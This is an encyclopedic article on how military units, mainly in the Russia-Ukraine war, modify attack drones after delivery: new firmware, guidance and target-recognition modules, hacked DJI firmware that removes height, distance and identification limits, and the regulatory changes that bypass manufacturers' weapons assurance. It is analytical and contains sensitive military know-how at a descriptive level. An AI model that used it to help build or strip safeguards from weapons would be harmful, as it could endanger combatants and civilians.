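# Field modification of autonomous weapons outside the manufacturer's assurance process

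## Drones, guidance and weapons assurance

In a field modification, a fighting force changes what a weapon does after delivery without putting the change through the manufacturer's checks. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, the modified weapons are mostly small drones. Units replace the flight-control software, add modules that steer the last part of an attack, and build their own target-recognition software. Armies and manufacturers normally collect evidence that a weapon will behave as claimed before soldiers use it. Some of that evidence may no longer apply once a unit has changed the weapon. How much still applies depends on the drone's components, what its software does, and what the earlier checks covered.

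### The parts of an attack drone

The typical attack drone of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, whose pilot sees through its camera. One radio link carries the picture to the pilot's goggles, and another carries the pilot's commands to the drone. A small onboard computer, the flight controller, turns those commands and its own sensor readings into motor speeds. Firmware, the software stored in the drone's electronics, governs how the drone flies, how its radios behave and what it does when something fails, such as when it loses the pilot's signal. The payload is an explosive charge, which usually destroys the drone when it detonates.

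Crews can reconfigure much of a drone themselves. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the same frame can become a one-way attack weapon, a bomber, a reconnaissance aircraft or a radio relay, depending on what its users attach. The study draws on dozens of interviews and covers the period up to the end of 2024.

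Some drones also carry a second computer that processes the camera image. Ukrainian firms sell these computers as separate modules for use on many different drones. The modules are often smaller than a bar of soap, and some have their own camera. When a module takes over, it supplies the steering commands in place of the pilot, and the flight controller carries them out as before. A drone can therefore gain a new behaviour without any change to its frame, motors or explosive charge.

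### Jamming and the lost link

A jammer transmits strong radio energy on the frequencies a drone uses, so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. It can block the pilot's commands, the video feed or the satellite signals the drone uses to work out its position. FPV drones are most vulnerable to losing video, because nearly all pilots steer by it. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* calls video transmission an acute vulnerability for both sides. It also says Russian jammers are much better at drowning signals in noise than at faking them.

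According to CSIS, Russian units use large installations to disrupt radio over wide areas and portable jammers to protect single valuable objects within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. The portable jammers cut the link during the final approach, when the pilot most needs it. Ukraine's own jammers also often disrupt Ukrainian drones in the same airspace. Hills and buildings block radio waves too, so a drone may lose contact when it descends behind them towards its target.

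Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, rising to 30 to 50 percent with highly skilled pilots. Jamming is one cause of the failures, along with signal delay, pilot error and moving targets. Interviewees put the success rate with automatic steering at 70 to 80 percent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but by its own figures the gain is larger than that over an ordinary pilot and closer to twofold over a highly skilled one. The figures are estimates from soldiers and from companies, some of which sell the guidance, so they are better evidence that automatic steering helps than of how much it helps.

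Armies have answered jamming in three main ways, one of which is to change the radio. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes a move to new frequencies and to digital links that hop between frequencies many times during a flight. Jammers then have to cover a much wider band.

A second answer to jamming is to steer the drone through a thin optical cable that unrolls behind it instead of by radio. Jammers cannot disturb the cable, and it also works in basements and tunnels. However, the spool is heavy and the cable catches on trees. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres for January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that cable drones now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

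The third answer to jamming is to let the drone finish the flight alone. The pilot picks the target while the drone is outside the jammer's range, and the drone no longer needs the link once it flies into range. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, well over the radius of a portable jammer. Such guidance does not seem to have solved the jamming problem everywhere, since seven in ten of the drones the National Guard flies are controlled by cable, though Trench Art, a defence newsletter, says it largely has. Jamming is pushing Russia towards automation too. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russian long-range attack drones can now navigate by stored images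 of the terrain, because Ukraine jams the satellite signals.

### Four functions that software can take over

"AI drone" is a loose term because software can take over four jobs in an attack, and a drone may automate one of them while a human does the rest.

Navigation means getting from the launch point to the target area. The Russian drones in Murdoch's report automate this, as do Ukrainian long-range drones, which compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. One of the Ukrainian drones, the Lyutyi, can fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that operators still control most of its final approach manually.

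With target lock, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it. The software then follows that object, or that patch of the image, from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. Automatic steering in this last part of an attack is called terminal guidance. In a demonstration that NPR watched, the pilot marked an old car moving along a dirt road, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew to the car unaided. The software does not need to identify the object, since it only has to find the same thing again in the next image.

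Target recognition software detects objects in the camera image and assigns each to a class. ZIR, a Ukrainian product in the CSIS study, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, and locks on from about a kilometre away. The output may be only advisory, such as a box drawn around a vehicle on the pilot's screen. The rest of the system determines what happens once an object is labelled "tank" or "civilian car".

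The last step, the decision to attack, has largely stayed with people in Ukraine. CSIS found at the end of 2024 that humans made the engagement decisions, and the head of the Lupynis test team told NPR in October 2026 that humans select the target. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), a report in a Norwegian technical weekly, describes drones that pilots still fly by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

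These jobs are less distinct than the list suggests. A pilot who activates a target lock has decided to attack, but if jamming then cuts the link, the pilot cannot reverse the decision, even if something new comes into view in the remaining seconds. If a drone combines recognition with target lock and nothing requires a person to confirm the choice, the software has in effect taken over the fourth job. CSIS describes ZIR's maker as working towards a system that flies to a zone and finds and attacks targets there without communication. On the usual definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention is autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which covers weapons meant to engage only targets that an operator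 has selected. Adding a module or omitting a confirmation step can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one.

### Assurance and who provides it

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a given weapon, used in a given way, will behave as claimed. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a version for the US Department of Defense in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. In their framework, the central claim about any system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". Developers break this claim into smaller ones and support each with tests, analyses or inspections. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the argument or sends it back.

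A military can accept a weapon without being certain how it will perform. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, calls for rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials, which should give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. The earlier version used the word "ensure". Paul Scharre, whose annotated copy CNAS (2023) published, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is probably also more honest, since nobody can test a neural network against every scene it may encounter.

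The work forms a chain in which each link relies on the ones before it. Countries divide it differently, and Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the roles open, but a typical division looks like this:

| Link | What it settles | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the weapon must do, where and against what | The state names the need; the manufacturer writes the specification |
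| Technical tests | Whether hardware and software meet the specification | Manufacturer |
| Safety assessment | What can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad | The manufacturer analyses; the state accepts the remaining risk |
| Operational tests | Whether soldiers can use the weapon in realistic conditions | State |
| Legal review | Whether the weapon and its intended use are lawful | State |
| Approval | Whether forces may buy and use it | State |
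| Control of changes | Which versions are in service, and which changes call for new tests | Both |

A manufacturer can supply facts for the legal review but cannot carry it out, because the duty falls on states under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A weapon can also need approval more than once. DefenseScoop reports that in the United States, with some exceptions, an autonomous weapon needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins. In Ukraine, the corresponding approval step is codification, which registers a product as a military supply item.

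Field modification affects change control more than any other part of assurance. Kapusta and colleagues call for a procedure for requesting and reviewing every modification, checks that only the correct configurations are in use, and a fresh assessment after any major change. They count retraining a model as a modification, so even a conscientious manufacturer has many modifications to review, because Ukrainian engineers repeatedly retrain their recognition software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage.

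A configuration is the exact combination of airframe, electronics, software versions, settings and payload in one weapon. Assurance should attach to a specific configuration and use, because a change in either can affect how the weapon performs. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer tests a drone with target lock over open fields in daylight, with a one-kilogram payload, and finds that it reliably hits a moving truck. One unit then changes the configuration by fitting a two-kilogram payload. The heavier drone responds more slowly to steering, so its corrections come late and it may miss by more. Another unit keeps the configuration but changes the use, flying the drone at dusk down a street full of parked cars, where the lock may slip from the truck to something beside it. The manufacturer's result is still true, but only for the configuration and conditions it tested. Both drones may still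 work well, but neither unit can rely on those tests to show that they will.

ZIR's module is meant to fit almost any strike drone, but its maker told CSIS that each new drone type needs manual adjustment and that integration takes several weeks to a month.

Ukrainian defence industry executives said in an earlier CSIS study, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, that Russian forces once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation and now may need only two or three days. Molloy argues that small, expendable drones should not carry the same regulatory burden as crewed aircraft. This is hard to dispute for airworthiness, because an FPV drone carries no one and its users expect to lose it. The argument is weaker for checks on what the drone hits, because the harm from hitting the wrong target does not depend on the drone's price.

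### How drones reach the units

Most drones come from Ukrainian manufacturers. Molloy counts more than 500 of them in 2025, and they produced 4.5 million FPV drones that year. The state buys drones on a large scale, but its early purchases of automated models were small. In 2024 it bought 10,000 drones with AI functions, while the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The state has also begun to codify guidance modules as separate products so that it can buy them without a drone. Volunteers and private firms started much of the work on military AI before government bodies developed their own capacity, and many volunteer teams still depend on donations. Company engineers and soldiers work on the same machines in mobile repair vans and in workshops near the front or inside units, and soldiers also make their own changes. One soldier told Molloy that a shop-bought Mavic, a Chinese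 consumer drone, flies three kilometres, but that with the unit's changes to its radio equipment it flies fifteen kilometres out and fifteen back, given luck and no jamming.

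## What counts as field modification, and who permits it

The soldier's altered Mavic is a clear case of field modification because the unit changed it after delivery, without the manufacturer's checks, and it now flies much further. Much of what soldiers do to drones meets only some of these conditions.

### Repair, configuration, updates and new weapons

Repair brings a drone back to the state its maker tested. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Правила технічної експлуатації безпілотних авіаційних комплексів І класу державної авіації України*, draft rules written before the full-scale invasion for maintaining small military drones, define repair as work that restores a drone's working order. A drone is in working order when it can perform all the functions required of it. A soldier who swaps a burnt-out motor for an identical one restores those functions without adding new ones.

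Ordinary configuration means choosing among options the maker has provided for. The draft rules permit only the combinations of weapons and sensors listed in a drone's flight manual. A crew that picks a listed payload is not modifying the drone, even if it handles differently as a result, because the maker has had the chance to test that combination.

A manufacturer's update falls outside the definition because the maker designed the change and can test it, even though the update may change a drone's behaviour more than any workshop does. Under the draft rules, when industry representatives carry out a change that a maker's technical bulletin calls for, one of them and the unit's senior engineer both sign the drone's logbook. It seems very unlikely that anyone would keep that logbook for a drone that will fly once.

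A unit that builds a drone from scratch is the manufacturer, so there is no outside manufacturer's evidence to lose, and any checks are up to the unit. Captured drones fall somewhere between building and modifying. RBC-Ukraine describes a Russian laboratory that takes captured Ukrainian drones apart, updates their firmware to work on Russian frequencies and assembles new drones from the pieces. Some of the parts may come from a drone that was tested, but the test results are of little use to an enemy who has probably never seen them.

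### Where the line falls in practice

| Change | Field modification? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced motor | No if it is the same model, otherwise usually yes | A different motor changes how the drone responds to commands |
| Larger battery | Yes, unless the maker lists it as an option | It adds range, but also weight |
| Retuned flight settings | Only outside the limits the maker leaves to users | Inside those limits, the maker expected the change |
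| New firmware | Yes, unless the maker released it for that drone | Firmware controls flight, radio links and responses to faults together |
| Added guidance module | Yes, if the unit fits it without the maker's checks | Software now steers the last part of the attack |
| New recognition model | Yes, unless the developer tested and released it for that system | The same drone may now label different objects as tanks or civilian cars |
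| Approved module on an unapproved drone | Yes | Nobody has tested the two together |

The condition most open to dispute is that the change "alters what a weapon does". Taken literally, it would cover a strip of tape, because the tape adds a gram. It is more useful to ask whether the change casts doubt on anything the maker claimed about the drone. A heavier battery is an ordinary example, because it makes the drone fly further than the range on its data sheet and perhaps turn less sharply.

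How much a change matters has little to do with how visible it is. An oversized battery is easy to see, and the worst it is likely to do is make the drone fly badly or crash. A new recognition model can't be seen from the outside, but it can change what the drone attacks if the drone acts on the model's labels without human approval.

An approved module on an unapproved drone is the hardest case, because the module and the drone may each have passed their own tests. Those tests do not show that the drone will respond to the module's steering commands in time. ZIR's maker needs weeks to fit its module to a new type of drone, which suggests that much can go wrong in the fitting. The change is a field modification if a unit moves the module to the new drone by itself. It is closer to a manufacturer's update if the module's maker does the fitting and tests the result, even if the drone's maker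 does not know about it.

The definition also misses some changes made by company engineers who work beside soldiers near the front. Suppose an engineer rewrites a drone's software overnight at a pilot's request and skips the company's usual tests. Strictly, this is not a field modification because the engineer does not belong to the using force, yet the drone is as untested as if a soldier had done the work. For assurance, whether the change went through the manufacturer's process matters more than who employs the person who made it.

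### Inside the workshops

In Ukraine, soldiers routinely modify drones after delivery and divide the work among specialists. In June 2026 ArmyInform, the defence ministry's news agency, described the workshop of the Korsar battalion in the 38th Marine Brigade. The soldier in charge of firmware, call sign Manuti, said that most of the workshop's FPV drones arrive fully assembled, but almost every one needs further changes before use. One specialist handles assembly and soldering, and another looks after the ground equipment and the repeaters, which extend radio range. Manuti analyses and installs firmware and tests the drones before missions. The brigade staffed the workshop with existing soldiers who understood electronics and could solder.

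Manuti says that serious factory defects are rare. The workshop therefore mainly fits working drones to particular missions and conditions rather than repairing defective ones, so much of its work counts as modification.

In *From repair to innovation*, engineers at another frontline workshop describe their routine to the Ukrainian news site Texty. When drones come from a manufacturer they know, they spend up to five minutes checking the video, controls and motors of each one, then another 15 to 30 minutes changing frequencies and settings and fitting the remaining parts. They test-fly drones from an unknown manufacturer in a field, which takes about half a day for a batch of 15 to 20.

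The same engineers repair, configure and modify drones in one workshop. When a batch of drones had faulty video, an engineer found and fixed the problem in an hour, which was repair. Changing the radio frequency is probably ordinary configuration if the maker left it adjustable. Pilots later realised that Russian forces were locating their launch points from the drones' strong radio signals. The engineers changed the code so that pilots could vary the signal strength in flight, and installed it on all their drones. That was a field modification, as was moving the antenna, which improved control during the final approach. The workshop has also fitted larger batteries and designed whole drones of its own.

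Its engineers send large bomber drones such as the Vampire back to the manufacturer if they will not take off because of a software problem, or if they crash for no clear reason. Small drones stay at the front even when the factory caused the fault, because delivery alone would take two days each way.

The checks in these workshops confirm that the video feed works, the motors turn and the drone responds to commands. For a small drone under a pilot's control, that may cover most of what can go wrong in the air. The checks do not show what guidance or recognition software will do near a target, because the engineers were not testing for that.

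The practice is widespread. The USCC, a Ukrainian security think tank, says virtually every Ukrainian unit now has a frontline workshop, and larger units can afford separate ones for FPV drones, Mavics and heavy bombers. How units first got their drones partly explains this. According to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, drone units were badly underfunded early in the full-scale war. Volunteers raised much of the missing money, and private assembly projects multiplied, many in makeshift home workshops. Ukrinform's *Military demonstrate how ordinary drones transformed into lethal weapons* describes an army workshop that reworks volunteer-supplied drones and fits them with explosives before soldiers fly them.

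Russian media describe similar Russian workshops. In the Izvestia newspaper article *Техника из печати*, Korneev (2026) reports that field workshops assemble, repair and modernise drones round the clock. *Дроноводы из секретной мастерской «вернули» ВСУ их беспилотник*, from the Russian defence ministry's television channel Zvezda, shows a workshop close to the front that handles the full cycle of work. These reports and ArmyInform's are good evidence that the workshops exist, but much weaker evidence of how well the altered drones perform, because they are partly publicity.

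Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, also began outside the defence industry. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces it to small teams of engineers and volunteers working in garages. Reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. The state later paid to expand production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge of it. By September 2025, Russian forces were launching about 2,200 drones a month of one version, the Molniya-2, compared with roughly 400 of the better-known Lancet. All mass-produced versions carry some basic AI, including software that can finish an attack if the pilot loses the link.

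The Molniya is not a field modification, because its garage builders had no manufacturer whose checks they could bypass. But it followed the same order, with combat use first and official backing afterwards. CSIS describes the state as scaling up such designs only after "battlefield validation". Such validation can show that a drone hits enough targets to be worth buying, but it is a poor way to find out how often the drone hits the wrong thing unless somebody is counting.

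### What Ukraine's rules permit

Permission to buy, change or fly a drone doesn't provide assurance, which requires evidence of how the drone will behave. The two are easy to confuse because both can end in a signature. Since 2025 the Ukrainian government has loosened permission requirements at nearly every step between the factory and the launch site. Its notices show fairly clearly which checks it dropped and which it kept.

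**Codification.** On 2 March 2026, the government stopped requiring the state to confirm that it needed a product before the product could go through codification, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a law firm's summary on sk.ua. *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, explains that manufacturers now also approve their own technical specifications without the state customer's consent. A technical evaluation and a public duty to enter the specifications in a state register remain. Removing the state's consent weakens assurance more than removing the confirmation of need, because a manufacturer now writes the standard against which it measures its own product. The confirmation of need concerned demand rather than the product's behaviour, so ending it has little effect on assurance.

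**Acceptance.** Under a government decision of June 2025, the state no longer has to send a representative to accept finished drones. According to dev.ua's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed the acceptance of drones and electronic warfare*, the manufacturer can test the drones itself and issue a quality certificate for each one. The certificate states that the drone matches its declared characteristics and is safe and serviceable, and the manufacturer is responsible for the certificate's accuracy. The ministry's notice on codification confirms that the certificate is enough for purchase, with no further state oversight.

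The manufacturer's tests therefore matter more than they used to. But a certificate describes a drone as it left the factory, so in a brigade that alters almost every drone, few certificates fully describe the drones that crews launch.

Ukrainian military units can now buy parts such as motors and batteries directly, as well as complete drones. The government no longer requires suppliers to prepare a full set of documents for each codified product, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government simplifies procurement of unmanned systems, electronic warfare equipment, and their components*. Purchases still fall under a government procurement procedure, but the ministry mentions no check that a part suits the drone it will go into.

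From 1 January 2026, units could pay for parts from their general budget funds, not only from special funds. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine explains in *Military units will be authorized to procure drone components* that the money will help soldiers adapt drones to specific missions, so the state is funding field modification as well as tolerating it.

Until September 2025, a Ukrainian unit needed authorisation from the Command of the Logistics Forces to take a drone apart or add components to it. Under the rules in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration*, a unit may now reconfigure any drone with whatever components it thinks necessary. The only record still required is an "act of change in technical condition", which the unit's commander approves without higher authorisation.

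BRDO's *Write-off of military property* (2025) describes the scope slightly differently, limiting the aerial part of the rule to Class I drones. BRDO is a Ukrainian regulatory reform organisation that helped prepare the change. Class I includes small battlefield drones, so the difference hardly matters for FPV drones.

The record comes from the rules on military property and is mainly for accounting. When a drone is lost, the unit attaches the act to the paperwork that removes the drone from its books. The list of attachments also includes photographs or video of the loss and the drone's technical passport, if they exist. It does not include a test report, and the ministry forbids officials to ask for any other documents.

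BRDO translates the key terms as "completing" and "de-completing" a drone, which shows the emphasis on physical parts more clearly than "reconfiguration" does. A unit can install new firmware or a new recognition model without adding or removing any part, and on a natural reading it would then have nothing to record. If so, the records would include a new battery but omit the software changes that can matter most to an attack.

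**Flight rules.** In July 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence stopped applying its flight rules for state aviation (Order 661 of 2016) to all single-use drones, whatever their class, and to reusable Class I drones under 15 kilograms, according to its *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. Most types no longer need an entry in the civil aircraft register, and crews of Class I drones no longer need a flight medical examination. The unit commander must still issue an order permitting the drone's operation. The exemptions last for the period of martial law and three months after it.

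The ministry had good reasons for the exemption. Officials said that units could not meet some of the old requirements in intense combat, and one rule required operators to put their contact details on the drone. Most of the dropped rules concerned flight safety and crew fitness, so removing them has little bearing on target selection. But the exemption depends on whether a drone is single-use or small, not on how much its software decides, so a piloted FPV drone and a one-way drone that picks its own targets are treated the same.

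At the end of this chain, the manufacturer has tested and certified one version of a drone, and a commander has permitted the use of another. The commander may well be the right person to judge what the unit needs, but approval does not replace testing, and none of these notices includes an instruction to test the modified version. Good workshops test it anyway because their own pilots depend on the result.

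### The American version

The United States has adopted part of this approach, though it is not under the same pressure. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo signed by defence secretary Pete Hegseth on 10 July 2025, calls for "24-hour modifications by frontline personnel". It mainly covers Group 1 and 2 drones, which weigh up to about 25 kilograms. Hegseth argued that these drones resemble munitions more than expensive aircraft, and that risk avoidance was the military's main risk.

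Officers at the rank of colonel or navy captain hold the main authority and may not delegate it to lower ranks. They may buy, test and train with small drones, including laboratory prototypes, commercial products and airframes that troops have made. They may also issue the authority to operate, the formal approval for using a system, but the drones must stay off the department's networks. Larger purchases need approval from a general, an admiral or a civilian of equivalent rank.

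The memo restricts parts more tightly than Ukraine's notices do. The department's Blue List is a register of approved drones, components and software. A drone that troops build with critical components from the list needs no separate certification. Parts from certain foreign suppliers that US law treats as a security risk remain largely prohibited outside research, training and testing. These controls cover where a part comes from and whether it could leak data, but not how a particular combination of approved parts will fly or what it will hit.

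Hegseth also wanted troops to be able to swap software packages, and wanted firmware updates to take only hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a quick decision by a commander. He called for daily data collection so that models could be retrained every night. A cybersecurity check can find malicious code or a vulnerability, but it is not designed to detect whether retraining has made a model worse at telling a truck from a bus.

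Some limits remain, though most small drones no longer need to meet airworthiness requirements. The colonels may test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal, and only in controlled environments. Arming a small drone still involves a weapons board, which has 30 days to answer a request, much longer than a 24-hour modification takes. The memo does not explain whether a change to an already armed drone requires another request to the board. It cancels two earlier policies on buying and using small drones, but not the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), the lawyer Michael Meier warns that buying decisions at lower levels could let new weapons reach the battlefield without a legal review.

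Less than a year later the department moved some of this power back to the centre. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which Hegseth signed on 29 June under the department's new name, puts one official in charge of nearly all drone programmes and of the software for autonomy and swarms. This official sets safety certification standards and can halt the fielding of any system. The memo does not withdraw the colonels' authority, but how much freedom they keep will depend on what the standards require and whether they cover drones that troops have modified or only drones as manufacturers deliver them.

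### The case for local freedom, and a technician's complaint

The argument for letting units change their own drones is mostly about speed. Andrii Khoma, who commands unmanned systems in a Ukrainian special operations detachment, says that a radio frequency may work today and be jammed tomorrow. A workshop near the front can retune the drones at once, faster than any manufacturer could test and deliver a new version. Even a fully tested drone is useless on a jammed frequency. TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW* quotes a Ukrainian drone specialist who goes further, saying that standard models cannot stay effective for long and that every unit should have its own laboratory.

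Soldiers also learn things in combat that they would not learn on a manufacturer's test range. The Texty workshop's pilots discovered that their radio signals gave away their launch points. They would not have learned this from a test flight far behind the front, where nobody was hunting for them.

Kuzan's *NATO Must Learn from Ukraine’s Frontline Drone Labs* reports the most striking number for this side: the success rate of FPV missions in Khoma's own units rose from about 30 percent before they had a workshop to 70 percent afterwards. This is one commander's before-and-after comparison. The pilots may have improved over the same period, and the drones probably did too. CSIS's interviewees also claimed a success rate of about 70 percent for automatic steering, so it would help to know what the workshop changed. Even so, a gain of that size is hard to attribute entirely to luck, and a commander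 who had seen it would not willingly go back to waiting for the manufacturer to make changes.

Manuti, who makes such changes daily, thinks the biggest problem is the number of different drone models and configurations. He would pick a few of the most effective models, produce more of them, and standardise their equipment and settings. His reason is speed, which is also the reason others give for allowing local modifications. A technician who faces an unfamiliar drone every week has to work out how it behaves before improving it, and every extra combination adds to the testing.

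Manuti complains more about what manufacturers deliver than about what workshops do to it, but each problem makes the other worse. Hundreds of companies supply the drones, and each workshop then changes them in its own way, so two drones of the same model may behave differently by the time they reach their pilots. Having fewer base models would not stop this, but it would make it easier to see what a unit had changed and to compare results between workshops.

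Some changes also reach the manufacturer. Manuti's workshop keeps in touch with manufacturers, who can correct shortcomings in later batches. If a manufacturer adopts and tests one of the workshop's changes, its checks cover that change in the next batch. They don't cover the drones the workshop altered earlier unless the manufacturer tested the same version.

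## New firmware and flight settings

The new firmware that Manuti's workshop installs does not change how a drone looks. Manuti told ArmyInform that even Ukrainian and Russian FPV drones often have similar hardware and differ mainly in their software and operating frequencies. It is therefore hard to tell from such a drone's appearance how it will behave.

### What firmware decides

Firmware must first keep the drone stable. A four-propeller drone cannot balance by itself, so the flight controller checks its sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors. Larger autopilot programs do much more. *Avis* (2021), a study of faults in drone software, reported that ArduPilot, which hobbyists started in 2007, had 25 operating modes, including takeoff, landing, flying to a set point and returning home.

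Firmware also determines what the drone does when something fails. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, a guide to another widely used autopilot, lists the possible responses, which are to ignore the fault, send a warning, hover, return to the launch point, land or stop the motors. Users choose a response for each fault, such as a lost radio link or a low battery, and set how long the radio must be silent before the firmware treats the link as lost. Until then, the drone keeps flying on the last command it received. Returning to the launch point is often sensible for a camera drone, but an armed drone that does so brings its explosive charge back to the crew.

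Other settings limit where the drone may fly. PX4 users can define a cylinder of airspace around the launch point and choose what the drone does if it leaves. Manufacturers set many of these limits on consumer drones.

Finally, firmware provides the interface through which a second computer, such as a guidance module, can send steering commands. *An Overview of the Drone Open-Source Ecosystem* (2021) describes the message formats that PX4 uses to exchange data with other components. A guidance module works as intended only if the firmware interprets its commands correctly, carries them out about as quickly as the module's maker expected, and does not override them.

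### Feedback control and why settings don't transfer

Most drones stay steady by means of a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The controller works from the error, which is the difference between what the drone should be doing and what it is doing. If the drone should be level but is tilted by ten degrees, the error is ten degrees. The correction is the sum of three terms:

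correction = P × present error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

The P, I and D settings determine how strongly each of three terms corrects the drone's flight. The P term pushes harder the further the drone is from where it should be. The I term builds up while a small error persists, for example in a steady side wind, until the correction is strong enough to remove it. The D term responds to how fast the error is changing and eases the correction off before the drone overshoots.

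A simplified example with only the first term shows why good settings for one airframe can be bad for another. Suppose each correction removes 80 percent of the tilt on the original airframe. Someone then copies the settings to airframes that respond more weakly or more strongly to the same command because their weight or motors differ. All of them start with a tilt of ten degrees, and a minus sign means a tilt to the other side.

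| Response to the same command | Tilt after one, two and three corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 6, 3.6, 2.2 | Levels out slowly |
| As on the original airframe | 2, 0.4, 0.1 | Levels out quickly |
| Twice as strong | −6, 3.6, −2.2 | Rocks from side to side, then settles |
| Three times as strong | −14, 19.6, −27.4 | Swings further each time and loses control |

With all three terms, the settings also depend on one another. *RouthSearch* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a textbook model in which the highest stable value for I depends on P, D and two constants that describe the drone and its flight mode. Someone who copies the settings to a different drone keeps P, I and D but changes the constants, and that change alone may make the second drone unstable.

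Wang and colleagues then searched for bad settings by flying simulated drones with PX4 and ArduPilot. They found that no single set of values suits every flight mode. In one case, all the values were within the range that ArduPilot's documentation recommends, but the drone circled its launch point and never landed because it could not get close enough for the firmware to begin the landing. With other values, a drone failed to stop in a braking mode that ignores the pilot's controls, and another crashed when told to hold its position.

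The researchers were looking for failures, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often it does in the field. The results do suggest that a short test flight under manual control could miss a fault that appears only when the drone tries to return by itself. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) counts hundreds of adjustable settings in flight-control software, so there is also a lot to check. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025, when *RisConFix* used a language model to diagnose unstable simulated flights and propose safer settings.

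Manuti says that every drone has its own PID settings and that after a firmware change "you won't get quality control anymore". He almost certainly means control of the drone in flight, not factory inspection. This is one technician's remark and not a measurement, but control theory gives good reason to believe it. New firmware may replace the old settings with its own defaults or apply the same numbers slightly differently. A pilot will usually notice that the drone handles badly and may be able to compensate, but guidance software tuned to the old handling may not be able to.

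### Open, closed and official firmware

**Open-source autopilots.** Anyone can read and change the code of the ArduPilot and PX4 autopilots, and by 2021 more than 65 companies were using ArduPilot. The Kyiv School of Economics reports that in 2022 and 2023 most Ukrainian drones relied on flight controllers and radio modules adapted from the hobby market. The ELRS radio system was open enough that military engineers and volunteers could adapt it quickly as Russian jamming moved between frequency bands. Ukrainian manufacturers have since developed more of their own systems.

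A manufacturer adapting an open autopilot before delivery and a unit adapting one afterwards both start with code that many people have already used and tested, and that outsiders can check for faults. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported the landing fault to ArduPilot's developers, who acknowledged it. But once a unit has changed the code, knowing that a drone "runs ArduPilot" is not enough to tell which tests still apply.

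**Closed consumer drones.** Soldiers on both sides fly drones from the Chinese company DJI, which opposes their military use. Since 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front has distributed altered firmware for them under the name "1001". According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware removes DJI's limits on height, distance and restricted areas, lets the drone fly without satellite positioning, and stops it from broadcasting the signal that detection equipment uses to identify it. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that the firmware lets the drone use larger batteries.

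DJI's tests are a poor guide to how a drone will behave when it flies further, with a heavier battery, in conditions the company tried to exclude. Shakirov also says users cannot restore the original firmware, so a unit that finds a problem cannot return to the version DJI checked.

In May 2025 the service centres that install the 1001 firmware said they had put it on 250,000 drones. The analyst Sam Bendett had questioned an earlier figure of 90,000 and considers such claims unverifiable. Shakirov finds them plausible because, with more than 400 service centres, each would need to alter only one or two drones a day.

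**Manufacturers' updates.** Manufacturers' software can also be faulty, although their own updates are not field modifications. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The company and the Air Force jointly reviewed the accident, technical authorities endorsed a software fix, and by 21 May the aircraft was flying again.

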